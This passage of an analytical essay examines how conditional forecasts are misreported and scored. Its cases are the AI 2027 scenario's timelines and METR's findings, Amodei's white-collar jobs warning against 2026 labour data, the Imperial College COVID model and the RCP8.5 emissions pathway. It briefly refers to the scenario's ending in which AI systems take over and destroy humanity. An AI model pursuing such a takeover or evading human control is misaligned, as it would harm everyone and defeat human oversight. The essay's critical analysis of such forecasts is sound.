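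Not everything in the scenario is ahead of schedule. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. The November calculation covers only how much AI speeds up AI research. But the rest of the scenario depends on that speed-up, so being early there matters more than being late on several smaller predictions.

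In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are now changing their minds too quickly, though he largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier post. He argues that METR's report is about automating AI research and provides no evidence that an automated researcher would soon lead to AI better than experts at nearly everything. That step might require data from other fields, which takes time to collect. He also suspects that Anthropic's progress depended more on computing power for experiments than METR allowed. His first objection is stronger, since even a perfect measurement of what happened inside one AI company wouldn't answer it.

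The record of recent forecasts gives some reason to take early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. But Todd scored forecasts of what AI can do, and the scenario's takeover ending also depends on what AI systems would want and whether people could stop them.

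The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the same post calls a pause or slower pace "incredibly urgent". If companies follow that advice, no one will be able to test the forecast. If they slow down only a little and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, people could reasonably disagree about whether the slowdown was substantial enough to excuse the miss. The forecasters could reduce that problem by stating now how much of a slowdown would count as substantial.

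### How the press reported the new dates

In January 2026 several outlets reported the authors' revised dates as a postponement of doomsday. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint from *The Guardian*, opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Readers who continued could correct that impression, because the article later described 2027 as a "most likely" guess, said that some of the authors had expected later dates, and placed the death of humanity in "one possible ending", in mid-2030.

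Sheridan (2026) wrote in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI destroys humanity in only one of the two endings, and not until three years after that date. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) likewise said the scenario had "predicted" humanity's destruction, and its opening paragraphs did not mention the other ending.

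All three articles reduced the condition to a single adjective, "unchecked" or "uncontrolled", before "AI development". Readers can easily miss the adjective, or take it as a description of AI development as it already is. Those who take it as a description arrive at the conjunctive reading, that development is unchecked and will destroy humanity.

The new date was misleading too. The reports compared 2027, the year the authors had considered most likely in 2025, with 2034, which their new model produced with median settings. Those settings were Lifland's by default, and he expected later dates than Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own median for AI better than top experts at nearly everything had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of two or three years rather than the seven implied by the headline comparison. The authors published a correction and wrote to each outlet, but only one replied,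 and it denied any error.

The journalists had some excuse, because the authors had put 2027 in their title, had not displayed their old medians prominently, and showed one person's settings on a website that many readers associated with someone else. After the articles appeared, they changed the default settings to Kokotajlo's.

They repeated part of the problem in November with the subtitle of their update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". It omits the assumption that there will be no significant deliberate slowdown, and "after all" suggests a return to an earlier prediction that 2027 would be the year, which they had denied making in January. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune"), a Chinese report on the update, was more careful in some ways. Its headline says only that a super AI researcher "may" arrive next year,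 and the article states the assumption about a slowdown and reports that METR's 80 per cent figure was a guess.

Gary Marcus, a retired professor of neuroscience, dismissed the scenario as a "work of fiction", according to the Irish Examiner. It is fictional in form, with an invented company and invented events, but so is a war game. A reader deciding whether to worry has to ask whether the steps are plausible.

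### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

Dario Amodei's best-known warning about jobs, published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025, was that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent "in the next one to five years". Axios attributed this to an interview with him but did not put it in quotation marks, so the exact words are the journalists', as is the phrase "white-collar bloodbath".

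Axios quoted Amodei imagining a world in which cancer is cured, the budget is balanced, the economy grows 10 per cent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". It described this as one very possible scenario. Amodei was less guarded elsewhere, saying that most workers were "unaware that this is about to happen".

The sentence contains no condition, but Amodei implied one when he suggested remedies such as retraining and a tax on AI use. He compared AI to a train that people can steer but not stop, which resembles the language of inevitability in news coverage. That November he stated a condition outright, saying that "without intervention" he could hardly imagine AI not having "some significant job impact". This claim is also milder than the one in May, since "some significant job impact" could fall far short of half of all entry-level jobs.

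The table compares the original sentence with versions from Morris (2025), a CNN (2025) newsletter, the title of a CNN (2025) video, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, and Quartz.

| Version | Wording | Change from Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Morris, same day | Cuts "could come within five years"; unemployment "as high as 20%" | Lower ends of both ranges lost |
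| CNN, video title | AI "could wipe out all white collar entry level jobs" | Half becomes all |
| CNN, newsletter | "Maybe in the next couple of years" | Five-year end lost |
| CBS News, November | AI could "spike unemployment within the next five years" | Size of the rise lost |
| Quartz, November | AI "will erase half" of these jobs in five years | "Could" becomes "will" |

CBS News and Quartz both quoted the condition, "Without intervention", in the next sentence, so readers who kept going would have seen it. The CBS headline also has a condition, "without guardrails", though it concerns the dangers of AI in general.

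The CNN newsletter treated the warning as advertising. It fairly complained that Amodei had given no evidence for the 50 per cent figure, and said his warnings felt "more like an ad than a PSA" (public service announcement). It compared him to the head of a soda company who announces that better soda will ruin the economy. The comparison is weak because software that does a paralegal's work might replace the paralegal, and soda could not. In November Reason (2025) called the warning "alarmism" and argued that the regulation Amodei wanted would help Anthropic by keeping out smaller competitors. That is a reason to look closely at his proposals, but it has little bearing on whether junior staff will lose their jobs.

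### What the labour data of 2026 can test

In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, contrasted McCrory's figures with Amodei's warning. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June, and job openings roughly matched the number of people looking for work. Workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude had not become more likely to be unemployed relative to other workers.

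To reach even 10 per cent, unemployment would have to rise by 5.8 percentage points, or about 10 million people in a labour force of roughly 170 million. So the early end of Amodei's range, May 2026, passed without anything close to the harm he described, and the late end is May 2030. A forecast that something could happen within one to five years isn't wrong after 14 months, but someone who thought every year in the range equally likely should now consider the harm somewhat less likely than before.

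Fortune has published Lichtenberg's article under two headlines. In one, McCrory explained why Amodei "was wrong", and in the other, why the bloodbath hasn't happened "yet". The second headline fits the evidence better. Lichtenberg concludes that the data undermine the scale and timing of Amodei's original warning but don't prove him wrong outright.

Overall unemployment may also be the wrong measure. Amodei's warning was about losing half of entry-level office jobs, and McCrory found that companies had become slower to hire young people in roles exposed to AI. A graduate who takes a job in a shop because no law firm is recruiting isn't counted as unemployed. Weaker hiring can have other causes and is far from the loss of half of these jobs, but it is the first effect one would expect if the warning were partly right.

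McCrory forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year. His forecast comes due in July 2027 and is much easier to score than Amodei's. He also acknowledged that much greater disruption was possible if AI began to automate innovation. METR's later findings suggest that this may have started inside at least one company, which is a reason to trust his forecast a little less.

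Amodei can't easily explain the good figures by saying that people heeded his warning. In June 2026 he was still calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income, so the intervention he wanted had not happened and the condition on his warning still held. If governments do nothing and unemployment is low in 2030, that will count against his warning.

Amodei has made his forecasts harder to score by changing his emphasis. In May 2026 he suggested that when AI automates 90 per cent of a job, people may expand the remaining 10 per cent and become far more productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described this as "changing the narrative". A month later he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". People should change their minds as evidence arrives, but critics can fairly ask which view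 he wants them to judge.

Anthropic has since presented its expectations as a set of scenarios. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, introduces them as "three levels of AI disruption", but the headline gives only one figure. In 2030, readers who see only the headline will probably compare that figure with the outcome, whichever level came about.

### The Imperial College report

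Epidemiologists had a similar experience with much better data. On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, which estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States in the "absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". The team called this condition unlikely. They expected about half as many deaths with milder measures, such as isolating the sick and protecting the elderly, and far fewer with stricter ones.

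Britain went into lockdown a week later. On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably not exceed 20,000, and some commentators concluded that he had cut his forecast from half a million. He replied the next day that he had not changed his estimates of how deadly the disease was. He had forecast half a million deaths if nobody did anything, and the lower number was his estimate with the new restrictions in place.

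The forecast of 510,000 deaths belongs in the bottom row of the scoring table because its condition failed almost at once. The forecast of 20,000 belongs in the top row because the restrictions did come in. It was wrong, since Britain had recorded more than 40,000 deaths by the end of that summer. Ferguson's clearest error was therefore being too optimistic, though he is usually accused of the opposite. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) later reran the Imperial model in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* and found that it would have forecast the first wave well if its users had assumed that each infected person infected about 3.5 others instead of 2.4.

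Phillip Magness (2021) nevertheless called the team's work a failure in *The Failure of Imperial College Modeling Is Far Worse than We Knew*. Critics like him often point to Sweden, which avoided a strict lockdown and had far fewer deaths than an uncontrolled epidemic would imply. But Swedes travelled less and kept their distance, partly on official advice, so the condition that people would not change their behaviour was not met there either.

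Sweden does support a different criticism, which is that even a sound forecast can be a poor guide to what a particular policy achieved. If people always become more careful when a dangerous disease spreads, the "do nothing" figure describes a world that no government could have chosen. Someone who subtracts actual deaths from 510,000 and credits lockdown with the whole difference is also crediting it with the effect of precautions people would have taken anyway.

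The philosophy of science paper *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) discusses how a model can change the epidemic it describes, because governments and the public respond to it. Comparing the model's output with later deaths is then a poor test of its accuracy.

### The highest emissions scenario

The usual misreading in climate science was the opposite one, treating a condition that was never very likely as the normal course of events. In 2011 researchers published four pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations up to 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, was named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would cause. In *RCP 8.5*, Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) assumed a large population, slow income growth, modest technological progress and no policies to limit climate change.

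This pathway was meant to represent the high end of what might happen without climate policy, but many scientists and journalists came to call it "business as usual". The phrase keeps only one of the pathway's assumptions, the lack of climate policy, and suggests that the rest will follow if people carry on as they are. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected that the pathway required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, more than some estimates of recoverable coal. The pathway leads to nearly 5°C of warming, while they expected about 3°C under the policies of the time.

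They worried that the exaggeration could make people give up, because cutting emissions looks hopeless when the starting point is so high. Readers who believe that nobody can stop the race to superintelligence may give up in a similar way.

Other researchers defended the pathway. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) showed in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1 per cent of it. But the four pathways differ little in their early years, so close agreement by 2020 doesn't show which one the world will be following in 2080. A better reason to keep studying high concentrations is that they could occur even with lower emissions, if warming soils and forests release more carbon than expected.

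If emissions end the century well below RCP8.5, it will be hard to tell how far the warnings succeeded. Part of the difference will reflect a heeded warning, since cheap solar power and climate policies have reduced emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Another part will come from assumptions about coal that were doubtful from the start. A debate that treats the scenario as either vindicated or debunked will miss one of these causes.

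### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Ferguson's team could use records from China and Italy and a type of model developed for influenza. Within weeks, they could test their assumptions against actual deaths. Climate scientists can run their models on past emissions and compare the results with measured temperatures. Nobody can check a forecast of AI takeover against earlier takeovers, so its critics and defenders have to argue about the reasoning, often by analogy.

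The conditions are also harder to observe in AI. Anyone could see whether British schools were open in April 2020, and researchers estimate the world's carbon emissions every year. But whether AI development is going ahead "unimpeded", or has slowed "substantially", depends partly on what companies do with models they haven't released. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks with access to internal data, but 凤凰网 points out that the public version of METR's report omits the specific evidence that faster growth in training computing power can't explain the acceleration.

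Warnings about jobs are closer to the older cases, because governments publish employment figures every month and researchers can compare occupations. Researchers will eventually be able to check even a forecast with a five-year range, but they may never be able to check a conditional warning of extinction. If companies slow down, the warning's condition isn't met and nobody can test it. If they develop AI quickly and everyone survives, that counts against the warning, though only slightly if the stated probability was 10 per cent. If they do so and everyone dies, nobody will be left to record that the forecast was right.
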